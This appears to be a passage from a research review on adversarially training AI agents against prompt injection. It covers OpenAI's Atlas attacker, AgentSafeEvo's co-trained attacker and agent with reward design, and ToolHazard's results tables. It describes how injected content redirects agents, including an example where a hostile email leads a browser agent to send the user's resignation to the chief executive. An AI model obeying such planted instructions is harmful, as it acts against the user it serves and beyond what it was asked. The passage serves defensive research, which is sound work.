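Google published a report on defending its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection in May 2025. Two of its authors, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, later worked on GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues place the Google report among earlier efforts that either used untrained attackers or trained them on narrow goals in a few environments. They claim that their own work mainly adds scale and breadth. Converting ordinary tasks into attacked ones makes this possible, because the tasks can come from all over the ordinary training data.

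OpenAI had already trained an attacker for one product, the Atlas web browser, whose agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker tests draft attacks in a simulator and reads the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. In one example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a hostile email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

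The company trained a new version of the browser agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It prioritized attacks that still worked, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. Training on attacks that still work should improve a product fastest, but it leaves fewer strong attacks for testing. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update. It expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

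### Two open projects with published mixtures

Smaller projects give more detail about their data. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Toucan, a synthetic collection of more than 1.5 million agent runs based on 495 real tool servers. A language model turned about 10,000 Toucan tasks into attacked ones, and a separate attacker model with 8 billion parameters learned to imitate both these and about 10,000 harmless tasks. The attacker and an agent of the same size then trained against each other, starting from 6,000 attacked and 6,000 harmless task outlines, so λ was about 0.5.

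This attacker has much more freedom than GPT-Red. It writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs, so it can produce harmful requests as well as prompt injections. Because of this freedom, no existing program can check the result, so a language model judges every run. The agent gets +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for doing the legitimate part of the task, and the attacker gets the negative of the agent's average reward. An agent that refuses a legitimate task under attack scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that completes the task but also obeys the attacker (−1 + 1 = 0).

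The attacker gets the highest reward for a task that defeats the agent every time, but, as in *AdvSim2Real*, the agent learns nothing from it. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the agent's results vary. The table compares the untrained agent with one trained against a fixed attacker and one trained with the complete method. The AgentHarm score measures how far the agent carries out harmful requests. ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator) and ToolHop (questions that need several tools) test ordinary ability.

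| Measure | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker, weighted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld, accuracy | 30.3% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| ToolHop, accuracy | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |

On AgentDojo, the fixed attacker accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. The complete method helped much more with harmful requests. It also made the agent better at ordinary tasks, but that gain, and part of the gain in utility under attack, could have come from training on the harmless half of the data. The main comparisons do not include an agent trained only on that half.

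The agent remained vulnerable to the attacker it had trained with. On 100 held-out task outlines, the final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained agent and 49.8% of the time against the final agent. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded much less often against the final agent, so this is partly because those attacks are easier to resist.

ToolHazard includes a clean-only comparison. Mou and colleagues generated 1,040 usable samples, each with a clean and an attacked version of the same environment. They used 711 for supervised fine-tuning on successful clean runs and the other 329 for reinforcement learning under attack. The reinforcement learning reward is the agent's score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's.

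The next table shows attack success after each stage. The project's own benchmark and the training data come from the same generator but use different environments. Other researchers built AgentDojo separately.

| Agent and training | Own benchmark | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean runs only | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean runs, then attacks | 18.1% | 18.3% |
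| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean runs only | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, clean runs, then attacks | 22.8% | 7.2% |

Clean training produced most of the larger agent's improvement on the project's own benchmark but almost none on AgentDojo. For both the larger and smaller agents, attack success on AgentDojo fell substantially only after training with attacks. There was a similar hint in ARLAS, where the agent trained only to complete tasks did slightly worse on AgentDojo than before training.

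Extra practice in the second stage probably does not explain the difference. Mou and colleagues also report versions whose reinforcement learning stage apparently included no attacks, and AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against them 27.1% and 13.1% of the time. The larger agent's task completion under attack on AgentDojo rose from 45.8% after clean training to 52.1% after training with attacks, so it did not become safer by completing fewer tasks.
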